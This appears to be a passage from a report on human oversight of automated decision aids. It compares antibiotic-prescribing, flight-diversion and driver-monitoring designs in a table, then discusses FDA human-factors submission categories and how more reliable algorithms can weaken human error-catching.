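| Shown on request | Judgement: input values with their times, and the guideline | Judgement: a ranking, after the crew name their own choice | Judgement: nothing while the car is moving |
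| Taught beforehand | Judgement: practice on past cases, including wrong advice | Judgement: what the ranking leaves out | Judgement: a demonstration of a silent failure |
| Reviewed later | Judgement: the drug choice, when laboratory results arrive | Judgement: a log of inputs and rankings | Judgement: glances and interventions, including on uneventful drives |
| Limit on the machine | Judgement: it cannot place an order | Rule: the captain has the final say. Judgement: it cannot change the route | Judgement: no faster than emergency braking can handle |
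| Confirmation | Evidence: only for a few dangerous conflicts | Judgement: both pilots agree before changing the route | Judgement: none in an emergency |
| Second safeguard | Judgement: a nurse asks about allergies | Judgement: a controller or dispatcher checks traffic | Evidence: automatic emergency braking |
| Fallback | Judgement: the hospital guideline | Judgement: the list without a ranking | Rule: the car stops if the driver does not respond |
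| Main test | Judgement: 50 doctors, two planted errors each | Judgement: full crews and a surprise diversion | Judgement: track tests and replayed eye movements |

The rules cover the car interface most closely because Regulation No. 171 was written for this task. The antibiotic design is supported by the most experiments, but most tested diagnosis rather than prescribing. The evidence for the diversion design comes mainly from one study of 32 pilots, which is enough to choose a starting point but not to finalize the design.

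A design also needs new tests when the product changes, even if the screen looks the same. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by agency staff, describes three categories of information that manufacturers submit to the regulator. A drug pump that switches from a monochrome display to a touchscreen needs a full report with a new user test. A lesion-detection program with an improved algorithm but the same interface needs only a conclusion and a short summary.

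That saves effort and is sensible for many updates, but a better algorithm can also lead people to check less, as the experiments with reliable automation suggest. Suppose an update cuts the antibiotic program's errors from 10 percent of recommendations to 2 percent, while doctors go from catching half of the errors to catching one in ten. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still followed then falls from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. Patients are still much safer, but the improvement is smaller than the fivefold drop in the program's errors. The FDA staff stressed that the categories determine only what a maker submits, not which tests it should carry out. The maker of the antibiotic program should therefore repeat the planted-failure test after a major update, even when the regulator does not ask for the results.
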